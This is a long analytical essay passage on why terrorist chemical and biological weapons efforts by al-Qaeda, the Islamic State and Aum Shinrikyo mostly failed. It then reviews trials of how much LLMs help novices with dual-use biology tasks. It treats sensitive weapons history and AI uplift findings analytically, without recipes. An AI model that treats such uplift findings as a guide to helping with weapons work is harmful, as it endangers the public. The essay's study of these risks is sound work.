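Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the American government's attempt after 9/11 to find out whether al-Qaeda had weapons of mass destruction, treats its anthrax project as a serious effort to match or exceed 9/11 in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*. In his account, Zawahiri personally ran a sophisticated project and kept it strictly separate from the lower ranks. He argues that al-Qaeda's leaders were not interested in crude poisons because they chose weapons for the damage they wanted to do rather than for ease of use. He considers disruption by the United States and its allies one likely reason why no such attack has happened.

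A newer article, *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025), goes further, stating that Ahmed and Sufaat set up a laboratory and obtained anthrax strains, and that only the American invasion stopped them.

Leitenberg reaches a much less alarming conclusion, as do Pita and Gunaratna. Ahmed wrote in his letters that he had failed to obtain a dangerous strain, and Leitenberg found no good evidence that Sufaat ever obtained one. In February 2002, the American commander in Afghanistan reported that his forces had searched more than 110 sites there and found signs that al-Qaeda wanted chemical and biological weapons, but no evidence that it had made any. American and Malaysian security officials later said the programme had been in an early "conceptual stage".

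The best support for the more alarming view comes from the March 2005 report of a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. It described al-Qaeda's biological programme as extensive, well organised and more advanced than analysts had thought. Some intelligence reports indicated that al-Qaeda had isolated an unnamed "Agent X", which Leitenberg takes to be anthrax. But the commission said questions remained about how reliable those intelligence reports were.

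Leitenberg reasonably replies that if analysts had known almost nothing about the programme before the war, any discovery would have made it look more advanced than they had thought. He also asked a member of the commission whether people should be less sceptical of this intelligence than of the earlier claims about Iraq's biological weapons, and the member said no.

Sufaat may be one source of the disagreement. Harmouch writes that Sufaat briefed al-Qaeda's leaders on what he described as successful work. He was reporting to a man who had dismissed his predecessor for poor results, and nobody senior to him was qualified to check what he said. Middlemen in Shapiro's model exaggerate for money, but Sufaat could have exaggerated to keep his position, or he could have misjudged his own results. If intelligence agencies learned of the briefing from people who had heard it, several reports of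 success could all come from his one claim.

Public boasts deserve even less weight. After 9/11, bin Laden and Zawahiri told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had nuclear and chemical weapons. According to a separate article from the Combating Terrorism Center, these statements were "not based in any reality".

The sceptics therefore have the stronger case about what al-Qaeda had achieved by late 2001. Their advantage is smaller than it looks, because Leitenberg worked mainly from declassified documents and press reports while Mowatt-Larssen had seen secret intelligence, although the secret reports that the commission described were themselves uncertain. Mowatt-Larssen's case about intent is stronger. Al-Qaeda's second-in-command took charge of the project and replaced its first specialist when he failed, and his subordinates tried to restart it while fleeing a war.

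Nobody knows how the project would have ended without the invasion. It had been running for about 29 months, and al-Qaeda had spent much of that time on a specialist who delivered little. The invasion, an external filter, is credited with stopping the project, but it could do so only because earlier internal failures had kept the project from finishing sooner. A database might list an effort like this simply as foiled.

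The Jamestown Foundation's *Three Explanations for al-Qaeda's Lack of a CBRN Attack* gives another reason to doubt that outside pressure was decisive. It argues that disruption alone cannot explain why al-Qaeda carried out no CBRN attack, because the group carried out devastating conventional attacks after 9/11 in Spain, Britain, Indonesia, Turkey and elsewhere. This is a fair point, but the same pressure could stop one kind of attack and not another. A biological programme needs specialists, equipment and a place to work for much longer than the few months a small cell needs for a bombing, so a police raid or an air strike is more likely to stop it before it is finished.

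### The Islamic State and other insurgents

The Islamic State had advantages that al-Qaeda's anthrax project lacked. It captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, in June 2014 and held it for about three years. It could tax residents, take over workshops and laboratories, and employ local staff without hiding them from the police. It developed chemical weapons and used them repeatedly in Iraq and Syria, mostly during ordinary fighting.

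Controlling territory also eases Shapiro's trade-off. Leaders can inspect a workshop in person, keep records in an office and punish a thief without worrying that he will go to the police. Spies and aircraft are still a danger. In January 2015 an air strike near Mosul killed Abu Malik, whom the US military described as a chemical weapons engineer who had worked in Saddam Hussein's programme. But the Islamic State's chemical attacks continued after his death, whereas al-Qaeda's anthrax effort had depended on one specialist at a time.

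Binder found that the Islamic State was not exceptional. At least 122 of the 284 CBRN attacks and attempts in START's database, or 43%, were close in time and place to an active insurgency. Al-Qaeda in Iraq, the Islamic State's predecessor, caused a surge in 2007, and the Islamic State caused another from 2014 to 2017. In 2010, nine of the 12 attacks were in Afghanistan. Binder thinks insurgents may be able to develop more advanced weapons than terrorists can, because they have more resources and more stable surroundings. He also sees their chemical attacks becoming more sophisticated over time.

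His figures for individual countries also allow a rough comparison of how often recorded CBRN events reached an attack or attempt.

| Country | Recorded events | Attacks and attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | 19 | 16 | 84% |
| Iraq | 52 | 42 | 81% |
| Afghanistan | 25 | 19 | 76% |
| United States | 125 | 49 | 39% |
| United Kingdom | 31 | 9 at most | 29% at most |
| Russia | 50 | 13 | 26% |

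The three countries at the top all had major insurgencies, and in each of them at least three-quarters of the recorded events reached an attempt. The gap between them and the United States or Britain is probably smaller than it appears, because arrests and trials make American and British plots public even when they never reach an attempt, while an insurgent commander who gives up on a chemical weapon leaves no court record. Russia is an exception, since Binder lists it among the countries with insurgencies but only about a quarter of its events reached an attempt.

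The Islamic State had people with experience of chemical weapons, but that experience was much less useful when the group tried to organise attacks abroad than it was on its own territory. Binder counts 36 CBRN plots worldwide that plotters abandoned or the authorities stopped between 2015 and 2020, and he links this wave directly to the group's expansion of operations outside its territory. In the Sydney case, a controller in Syria directed a few followers there, and neither of their chemical plots reached an attack.

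Comparing the Sydney plotters with fighters in Iraq suggests that a group cannot easily pass its knowledge on to members who have no safe place to practise. The comparison is not controlled, because the plotters also had different materials and targets, and a much more capable police force was looking for them.

The attacks in insurgencies also differed in purpose from the mass-casualty attacks that people debating AI have in mind. An insurgent may be satisfied if a chemical shell forces soldiers out of a position. Binder complains that researchers have confused insurgent and terrorist use for decades. Holding territory has helped armed groups use chemical weapons often, but none of those attacks killed thousands.

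### Does safe territory matter more than knowledge?

*Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors* (Lucey 2021), a master's thesis, compares the Islamic State with Aum Shinrikyo on six factors: safe haven, technical experts, money, production facilities, support from leaders and the ability to change technical approach. Lucey concludes that more safe haven, or a greater ability to change approach, makes a chemical weapons effort more likely. In his usage, changing approach includes settling for a simpler weapon when a complex one proves too difficult.

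The conclusion is plausible, but two cases cannot establish it. Both groups succeeded in using chemical weapons, so comparing them cannot show how groups that succeed differ from groups that fail. Al-Qaeda would have been a useful third case because it had a safe haven in Afghanistan from 1996 to 2001 and leaders who wanted these weapons, but failed to produce a working biological weapon.

Leitenberg describes two other cases in which having safe territory or trained people was not enough to succeed. Iraq's government had an entire state's territory and resources, but it tried to produce a chemical weapon from 1971 to 1978 and failed. Around 2003, two insurgent groups in Iraq had several chemists helping them make basic chemical agents, and both groups also failed.

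A safe haven is partly a way of gaining tacit knowledge, so the two are not separate filters. People acquire tacit knowledge through practice, which takes time, space and the freedom to make mistakes without being reported to the police. The chemical weapons expert Jonathan Tucker, whom Lucey quotes, observed that groups that developed toxic weapons had usually had these conditions. A safe haven may matter less to someone who already has the skill and a legitimate place to use it, as the FBI believed Ivins did.

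The evidence suggests that holding territory matters more than expertise for chemical weapons. Insurgents with modest skills have used them many times, while Binder finds that non-state actors in general rarely have much chemical or biological expertise. For biological weapons, lack of knowledge seems to be the bigger obstacle. Binder found very little serious work on them by insurgents, even those who held territory for years, partly because their technical resources were limited. Insurgents may also have judged biological weapons less useful in battle. The few sophisticated biological cases he knows of were crimes involving insiders.

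This distinction bears on Harmouch's warning that the conditions al-Qaeda enjoyed before 9/11 have returned. She cites a 2024 UN report of up to eight new al-Qaeda training camps in Afghanistan, and American officials who say they can no longer see clearly what is happening there. A new haven would give al-Qaeda time and privacy, but it had both in 1999, when Zawahiri concluded that he needed a specialist. In a book al-Qaeda published in 2022, another senior figure, Abu Muhammad al-Masri, told jihadist groups to place talented young people in leading universities and to work with scientists. More than twenty years after Zawahiri's message to Atef, al-Qaeda's leaders still seemed to think they lacked the right people.

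## Technical failure and the case of Aum Shinrikyo

Many attempts at violence fail because the people involved lack practical skills that specialists have and that nobody can get from reading alone. Ayman al-Zawahiri had been reading a book on biological and chemical weapons when he decided that al-Qaeda needed a specialist. He relied on Rauf Ahmed, who wanted money and could have gone to the police, although more books would have been cheaper and safer.

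### What written instructions leave out

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". An instruction to knead dough until it is smooth is most useful to people who already know how smooth dough feels. An experienced baker can also work out what went wrong with a bad loaf, while a beginner who followed every step usually cannot and so does not know what to change next time. In a long technical project, diagnosing mistakes may matter more than manual skill.

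Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, applied a similar distinction to terrorist training, using the Greek words *techne* for abstract technical knowledge and *metis* for practical knowledge that comes from experience. He argued, against a common view at the time, that the internet could not replace training camps, because reading supplies techne and an attack also takes metis. Among the European lone actors who had downloaded manuals, only Breivik directly killed anyone with explosives, which is consistent with Kenney's argument.

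Breivik's success also shows that people can acquire metis, or practical skill, without a teacher. Lacking it delayed him, forced him to scale back his plan, and made accidents and discovery more likely, but he was determined enough that it did not stop him.

Biological weapons require more of this kind of knowledge. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues from the history of the American and Soviet programmes that a team can have the right information and experts and still fail, because success also depends on intangible factors such as how managers organise the work and whether colleagues learn from each other. For her 2014 book on the same subject, she interviewed former weapons scientists from both countries and concluded that the greatest barrier is lack of access to specialised knowledge. Living organisms behave unpredictably because they are sensitive to their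 surroundings and handling, so experience matters more than it would with a more predictable material.

A summary of her work by her employer, George Mason University (2024), adds that even thorough knowledge of civilian biology does not translate easily into knowledge of weapons. If so, hiring a willing microbiologist would not have ended al-Qaeda's difficulties. The summary extends the argument to AI, on the grounds that new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. Researchers have since begun to test the claim about AI in laboratories.

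Janne Nolan's review, *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (2016), welcomes the book it discusses as an answer to exaggerated claims that governments and terrorist groups can easily build biological weapons and inevitably will. The book is more convincing about governments than about terrorist groups. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969 and the Soviet programme lasted until the early 1990s, so the scientists interviewed for the book had worked with older equipment. They were also trying to meet military requirements that a terrorist might not care about. But they had money, colleagues and no fear of the police. A terrorist group could therefore find the work easier in some ways and much harder in others, and the history of state programmes is not enough to determine which matters more.

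### Botched bombings and familiar weapons

Even conventional weapons often fail. On 21 July 2005, two weeks after suicide bombers killed 52 people in London, four men tried to repeat the attack, but all four bombs failed. On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner near Detroit with a bomb from al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, but the bomb mainly burned him. In May 2010, Faisal Shahzad, who had trained with the Pakistani Taliban, left a car bomb in New York's Times Square, but it smoked without exploding.

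Abdulmutallab had a bomb that others had made and Shahzad had instructors, so both had more help than most lone plotters get. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in the essay *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, calls most terrorists incompetent and points out that the typical attack kills or injures almost nobody. The American plot data partly support this. Of the mass-casualty plots in PIRUS-Plots that the authorities did not foil, only a quarter achieved their aim.

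Under these conditions, choosing a familiar weapon makes sense. The manufacturer has already tested a gun, and its owner may have fired it for years. An attacker who picks something new has to learn to use it, and practising takes time and may attract attention. He also usually gets only one attempt, because he is likely to be dead or in prison afterwards. Someone who wants to be sure of killing a few people may reasonably prefer a rifle to a weapon that could kill thousands but will probably kill nobody.

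Plotters do seem to reason like this. American plotters have turned from bombs to guns, and some of the abandoned CBRN plots that Binder found were replaced by plans for a conventional attack. Gwern sees the opposite tendency, that terrorists favor exotic and difficult methods such as bombing when easier ways to kill exist, and infers that killing is not what they care about most. But imitation would also explain the choice of bombs, however much terrorists want to kill. A bomb can be difficult for a first-time maker and still be familiar to his movement, which has used bombs for decades and celebrates the people who set them off.

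The preference for familiar weapons keeps people who might like to kill thousands from ever trying. It had little effect on Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. His followers were interested in plasma guns and giant mirrors in space. Some went to Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's papers on machines for causing earthquakes, and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. It also pursued biological and chemical weapons, and eventually killed people with the chemical ones.

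### Aum's money, members and freedom from the police

Most of what outsiders know about Aum's biological work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011; second edition 2012), a report for the Center for a New American Security. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, nobody seems to have questioned these people in detail about biological weapons before. Japanese investigators had been more interested in the chemical weapons, which had caused casualties.

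The interviewees were recalling events from about 15 years earlier, and Danzig and colleagues acknowledge large gaps. Nobody can repeat the most important interviews, because in 2018 Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers, including the heads of the biological and chemical work. Bleek's analysis is not a fully independent check, because he worked on the early stages of Danzig's project.

Asahara, born Chizuo Matsumoto, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. His movement had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center, reports tens of thousands of followers, presumably including those in Russia, and hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Bleek reports that the cult spent millions on unconventional weapons. That was a small part of its wealth, but hundreds of times what Zawahiri and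 Atef had set aside for al-Qaeda's chemical and biological programme.

The law also gave Aum unusual protection. Aum became a registered religious corporation in 1989, which brought tax advantages and made officials reluctant to interfere. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) relays an account that police had evidence the cult was making chemical weapons but could not prosecute because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. Parliament passed such a law within weeks of the subway attack.

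Aum's leaders moved towards mass murder gradually. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body secretly burned. The dead man's best friend then wanted to leave, and members killed him in February 1989. That November they killed a lawyer who had been working against the cult, along with his wife and baby son.

About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle personally carried out most of the later crimes. Bleek thinks that each crime made the next one easier, and made it harder to leave because they were already guilty of something serious. Danzig and colleagues found that the leaders persuaded, isolated or killed people who disagreed. They saw no sign that anyone resisted the change from conventional weapons to biological and chemical weapons. Clayton Waagner stopped because he felt revulsion, and Mushabib al-Hamlan went home to his family because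 he had doubts, but Aum members who changed their minds could be killed.

Asahara at first prophesied an apocalypse that his followers could avert. He later taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive. Finally, he taught that they should hasten it. This last change seems to have followed the parliamentary election of February 1990, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

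### Biological failures, 1990 to 1993

After the election, Asahara ordered his followers to obtain botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. They feared that the police could trace an order from a legitimate collection of bacteria, so they looked elsewhere. Bleek thinks the project most likely failed because they never had the right material. If he is correct, fear of the police contributed to the failure even though the police did not know about the project.

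Haste made the technical problems worse. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* dates both the first laboratories and the first release to March and April 1990. The cult had tested its product on mice, which showed no ill effects, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned did not become ill either. The leaders still released large amounts near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religion. As far as anyone knows, nobody fell ill and the authorities did not notice the releases.

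That autumn the police arrested three of Aum's leaders for fraud in buying land for a new compound, not knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant there. Aum's leaders thought the arrests meant a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. Danzig and colleagues describe the police's pursuit of Aum as remarkably lax, but found that even occasional or merely expected police action badly disrupted the weapons work. Because this attrition came from the leaders' fear of a raid, a database that records only what the police found would not include it.

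The biological programme restarted in 1992, apparently on Asahara's whim. This time it focused mainly on anthrax, although some members travelled to Congo in October to look for the Ebola virus. Seiichi Endo ran the programme, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Endo had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work on viruses. Anthrax is caused by a bacterium, so he was working outside his field and lacked the practical skill.

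Aum's anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines. Analysts had usually attributed this to incompetence, perhaps a clerical error. Two important members told Danzig's team that they had known the strain was harmless and had meant to make it dangerous by genetic engineering. Danzig and colleagues take this seriously, though Bleek calls their reconstruction speculative and thinks such work was almost certainly beyond the cult's abilities. The two members may also have preferred to look ambitious rather than careless. Either way, Aum began producing the strain in quantity in 1993 with no evidence that it could hurt anyone.

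Again nobody seems to have become ill, not even several members who accidentally breathed in the material. Neighbours of one cult building in Tokyo complained about the smell and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. The cult also tried botulinum toxin again in 1993, using small amounts against individuals and at a subway station, and this failed too.

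Asahara's way of running the cult contributed to these failures. He could start and fund projects without asking anyone, which is why a yoga movement had a weapons programme. But Danzig and colleagues found that he gave power and money to people who were poorly placed to judge the work. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that leaders exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara. Yazid Sufaat may also have exaggerated his progress when he briefed al-Qaeda.

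Secrecy added to the problem. The inner circle did most of the important technical work itself and even drove the trucks, while ordinary members staffed the production sites, often without knowing what the sites were for. This protected the secret but prevented the leaders from using many of the skills available among thousands of members. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, a START publication, finds similar faults in the cult's other programmes: unchecked fantasy, ideological restrictions and a capricious leader.

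### The chemical attacks

Aum had worked on both biological and chemical weapons, but it gradually shifted its focus to the chemical ones. In 1993 Endo and the chemist Masami Tsuchiya secretly made the nerve agent sarin. Asahara began to mention sarin in sermons, and the cult wrote songs praising it. From November 1993 the cult was building and equipping a plant to produce it on a large scale.

Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *Other Violent Incidents*, lists the 13 cases in which a court convicted Asahara. Six were attacks with chemical weapons.

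| Date | Target | Weapon | Deaths | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May 1994 | A lawyer opposed to the cult | Sarin | 0 | 1 |
| 27 June 1994 | A neighbourhood in Matsumoto | Sarin | 8 | about 140 |
| 2 December 1994 | A man who had sheltered a former member | VX | 0 | 1 |
| 12 December 1994 | A suspected spy | VX | 1 | 0 |
| 4 January 1995 | The head of a victims' association | VX | 0 | 1 |
| 20 March 1995 | Tokyo subway | Sarin | 13 | more than 5,800 |

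Bleek writes that Aum's attempts to assassinate people with agents other than sarin always failed, but the killing of 12 December with VX, another nerve agent, is an exception. In the 13 cases, 29 people died. Sarin killed 21 and VX one, and the other seven died in a kidnapping and in murders that involved neither agent. The list is incomplete because prosecutors limited the charges to speed up the trial, but it contains no death from a biological weapon.

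The ministry describes the plant as nearly complete in late December 1994, more than a year after work began, but it never reached the output Asahara wanted. Repeated accidents in both programmes did not persuade the leaders to stop.

By March 1995 the leaders expected a police raid, and Asahara ordered the Tokyo subway attack hoping to disrupt it. Leitenberg's 2019 presentation *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* notes that the cult made the sarin in a hurry. Haste therefore limited Aum's most notorious attack, as it had limited its first biological one.

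Fear of a raid led Aum Shinrikyo to dismantle its facilities in 1990, when it had no working weapon. By 1995 the cult knew how to make sarin, and the same fear led it to use the nerve agent. Danzig and colleagues are probably right that police pressure holds back weapons development. But once a group has a weapon, that pressure may bring an attack forward, and the police may not know which stage the group has reached.

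### Why the chemical programme got further

Danzig's explanation is that chemistry is easier to learn from instructions than biology. At the launch of the report he said that people need "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". In Kenney's terms, a chemist can get further on techne alone. Living things are also unpredictable, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out, which helps explain the difference. According to Global Security Newswire, the report also gives a more practical reason, that Aum could buy the equipment and materials for its chemical work on the open market.

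Aum's experience alone cannot prove Danzig right, because its chemical and biological programmes also had different people. Tsuchiya had a master's degree in organic chemistry and was working in his own field, while Endo was working outside his. The contrast between their results could come from the difference between chemical and biological weapons, from the two men or from both.

Danzig's condition that the chemist be "appropriately trained" also matters, because chemists have tacit knowledge too, and the accidents at Aum's plant suggest that its staff lacked some of it. The Iraqi insurgents and the Iraqi government that Leitenberg described both failed at the supposedly easier task, even though the insurgents had chemists and the government had a state's resources.

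Data on other groups still broadly support Danzig's view that chemical weapons are easier to develop than biological ones. In START's worldwide database, chemical plots reached an attempt much more often than biological plots did. But many of those chemical attacks used much simpler poisons than sarin, so they are weak evidence of how hard a nerve agent is to develop. Chemical weapons may also kill fewer people, because a chemical harms only the people it reaches, while some diseases spread from person to person.

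### What Aum's failures imply about other groups

Aum became the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism, as Reader (2012) puts it in *Globally Aum*, and it still appears in military training manuals. Because so few groups have attempted anything similar, both those who think such attacks are nearly out of reach and those who fear them rely on Aum's case.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, asked why a group with so much money and so many dedicated people had failed. He inferred that killing large numbers of people with biological weapons was far harder than the alarming predictions of the time implied. His article appeared only weeks before the anthrax letters, which showed that someone acting outside a government programme could kill with anthrax. But if the FBI was right, the sender had spent his career in a military laboratory, so the letters are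 weak evidence against Rosenau's conclusion about outsiders.

Leitenberg reaches a similar conclusion by checking old forecasts. After the subway attack, several senior American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such a weapon within five or ten years. About 25 years later, he found that the predictions had not come true. CTC Sentinel repeated the sceptical argument in September 2026, noting that a wealthy cult with its own scientists killed only 13 people in a crowded, enclosed subway.

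The 13 deaths in the Tokyo subway attack are a poor measure of what Aum could do. The cult had made the sarin in a hurry, and Danzig and colleagues concluded that its chemical programme was more capable than the attack revealed. The casualty figures are consistent with this. About one in 18 recorded casualties in Matsumoto died, compared with about one in 450 in Tokyo. The two counts are not fully comparable, since the Matsumoto figure comes from trial records and the Tokyo figure counts people who received compensation, which may include many mild cases.

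Rosenau's narrower claim about biological weapons is much better supported. Bleek, who is more worried than Rosenau, thinks Aum faced several separate obstacles. Even if it had obtained dangerous bacteria, it would probably have struggled to grow them, and its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves. He doubts that many other people would have fallen ill. Asahara came to think that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to lure groups like his into wasting their time. A few years later, Zawahiri drew the opposite conclusion from American warnings, and his project also failed.

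Danzig and colleagues put more weight on Aum's persistence. They point out that serious failures came before or alongside its successes, so another group's failed attempt may be a warning rather than a reassurance. Danzig compares the risk to Russian roulette, since most cults with bizarre ideas turn out to be harmless but eventually one does not. Bleek agrees, and describes how Aum kept trying to correct its mistakes through trial and error.

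That description fits the chemical programme better than the biological one. According to Wittes, the columnist David Ignatius wrote that such groups "keep coming back until they get it right", but Aum never got biological weapons right. In 1990 it released material that it had no reason to think was dangerous, and in 1993 it made the same basic mistake. Its most useful correction was to put its effort into chemical weapons, for which it had a better-qualified person.

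How much a group gains from repeated attempts depends on how much it learns between them. Suppose a single attempt has a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, a group that makes ten has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If every attempt fails for the same reason, such as unknowingly having the wrong material, ten attempts are hardly better than one. If the group learns, the chance could be well above 40%. Aum's biological programme was close to the case in which every attempt fails for the same reason, and its chemical programme was closer to the one in which the group learns.

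Few groups get time for ten attempts. Aum had five years because the police did not connect the murders, the complaints about smells and the evidence of chemical production, and for much of that time had no suitable law to use. Bleek recommends responding firmly to smaller crimes before a group commits larger ones. This would probably have worked against Aum, which had committed four murders before it released any chemical or biological agent. It would be less useful against someone with no criminal record and a legitimate laboratory job.

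Anyone who knew everything about Aum's biological work in the summer of 1993 would have seen a cult that failed whenever it tried to poison people, and might reasonably have decided to watch another group instead. Within a year, Aum had killed people in Matsumoto. Danzig and colleagues similarly write that partial knowledge of the programme at particular moments would probably have misled analysts. But the police cannot treat every inept group as the next Aum, because many would-be poisoners fail and never return with a better weapon, though nobody has counted them.

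## AI and the knowledge and skill an attack needs

In Richard Danzig's contrast between following a recipe and having a feel for laboratory work, the learner has the recipe but nobody to ask about it. That learner can now ask a chatbot, which runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on vast amounts of text. Chatbots answer follow-up questions, and many can comment on a photograph of a failed experiment. Several trials now provide evidence on George Mason University's prediction, based on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work, that AI will not remove the skill barrier.

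AI could give a user facts, a plan fitted to his skills and equipment, correction of his mistakes, and hands-on skill. There is strong evidence that it supplies facts and fairly good evidence that it improves plans and finds errors on paper. Its effect on hands-on skill is much harder to test, and there has been only one large trial.

### Facts and plans

Much of the relevant information was on the internet before chatbots existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, acknowledges this but concludes that novices can find and understand the information faster with AI than with internet searches alone.

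*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI helps novices with biology problems solvable at a computer. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy, and alternated between working with AI and with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, either with or without AI. The main models were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, all from 2025.

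The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the eight tests using the internet but no AI, and novices with AI beat them on three. That comparison may favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Five of the eight tests were also multiple-choice, so the novices did not have to work out what to ask, whereas a beginner with a real project would have to.

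Zhang and colleagues conclude that more people can now obtain enough rare knowledge to attempt to misuse biology. Their results support the claim about knowledge, but the researchers did not test whether anyone could use it in practice.

A plan is harder to produce than an answer because its parts have to work together. Anthropic ran two biology uplift trials on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, and listed them in its system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a new model. One trial was about virology protocols, which are step-by-step laboratory instructions. According to a wiki page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, people with only the internet averaged 11.6 critical failures, compared with 6.5 for people using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 4.3 for those using Mythos Preview.

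On those figures, the newer model eliminated nearly two-thirds of the critical failures. A plan with four of them would presumably still fail, but even if the average is four, a few plans could have none. A beginner may also carry out a sound plan badly.

### Correcting mistakes

AI might also help beginners work out why an attempt failed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that leading models had overtaken human experts at finding errors in written biology protocols, and warns that this could significantly lower the technical barriers to a weapon. However, "expert" here meant someone with at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and some laboratory experience. Zhang and colleagues cite a more demanding test, in which the best model outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting, even on questions from their own specialities.

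In tests like these, someone has already described the problem accurately, whereas a beginner in a laboratory first has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it well enough to get a useful reply.

A novice also has to judge the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were failing either to get the models' best answers or to recognise them. Separately from its safety trials of protocols, Anthropic (2026) had experts probe Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, and they found scientific errors that went unnoticed when users lacked expertise in the subject. Ayman al-Zawahiri similarly could not assess Rauf Ahmed's work without a second specialist. A novice can put the same question to several models, as Zhang's participants could, but models that learned from the same literature may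 make the same mistakes.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on skill comes from a randomised controlled trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Participants were assigned LLM help by chance, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

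The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most (81%) were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. After everyone had four hours of training in using AI, 77 were randomly assigned to work with AI and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Both groups then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represented parts of an advanced virology project.

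Hong and colleagues gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to work out the methods, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked but could not ask another person for help. The staff assessing samples did not know which group each came from, and the team had registered its main measure in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, was one of two funders. The team consulted the funders on the design, but the funders had no authority over it.

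Participants in the AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' automated safety filters. These initially included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, so the results mostly concern models from the first half of 2025.

The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Cell culture, which means growing cells and keeping them alive, was one of the three.

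| Result | AI and internet | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, everyone | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of a gap at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. By the usual 5% standard, AI had no significant effect among all participants, either on completing the core tasks or on any individual task. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group did significantly better at cell culture. But the tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would roughly double the P value. Cell culture was also one of several tasks in which a gap could have appeared by chance.

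AI also seems to have saved time on that task. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in speed on the other tasks.

### What the trial could have missed

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, too few for a precise comparison. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or increasing it to more than two and a half times what it would otherwise be.

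Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial therefore does not show that AI gives novices no help in the laboratory.

The team also combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio was 1.32, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 9%. The team chose this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

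In a second analysis of how far people got, Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group. The estimated probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The count of 21 is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so a single early advantage can show up many times. Still, someone with more than eight weeks might turn a head start into a finished project. The sessions totaled only 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, while Breivik spent almost 80 days on his farm.

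Beginners can evidently pick up some practical skills by watching videos and trying again, although Kenney argued in 2010 that the internet could not replace a training camp. More than half of the novices with only the internet managed cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn the tacit knowledge it requires from a mentor. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

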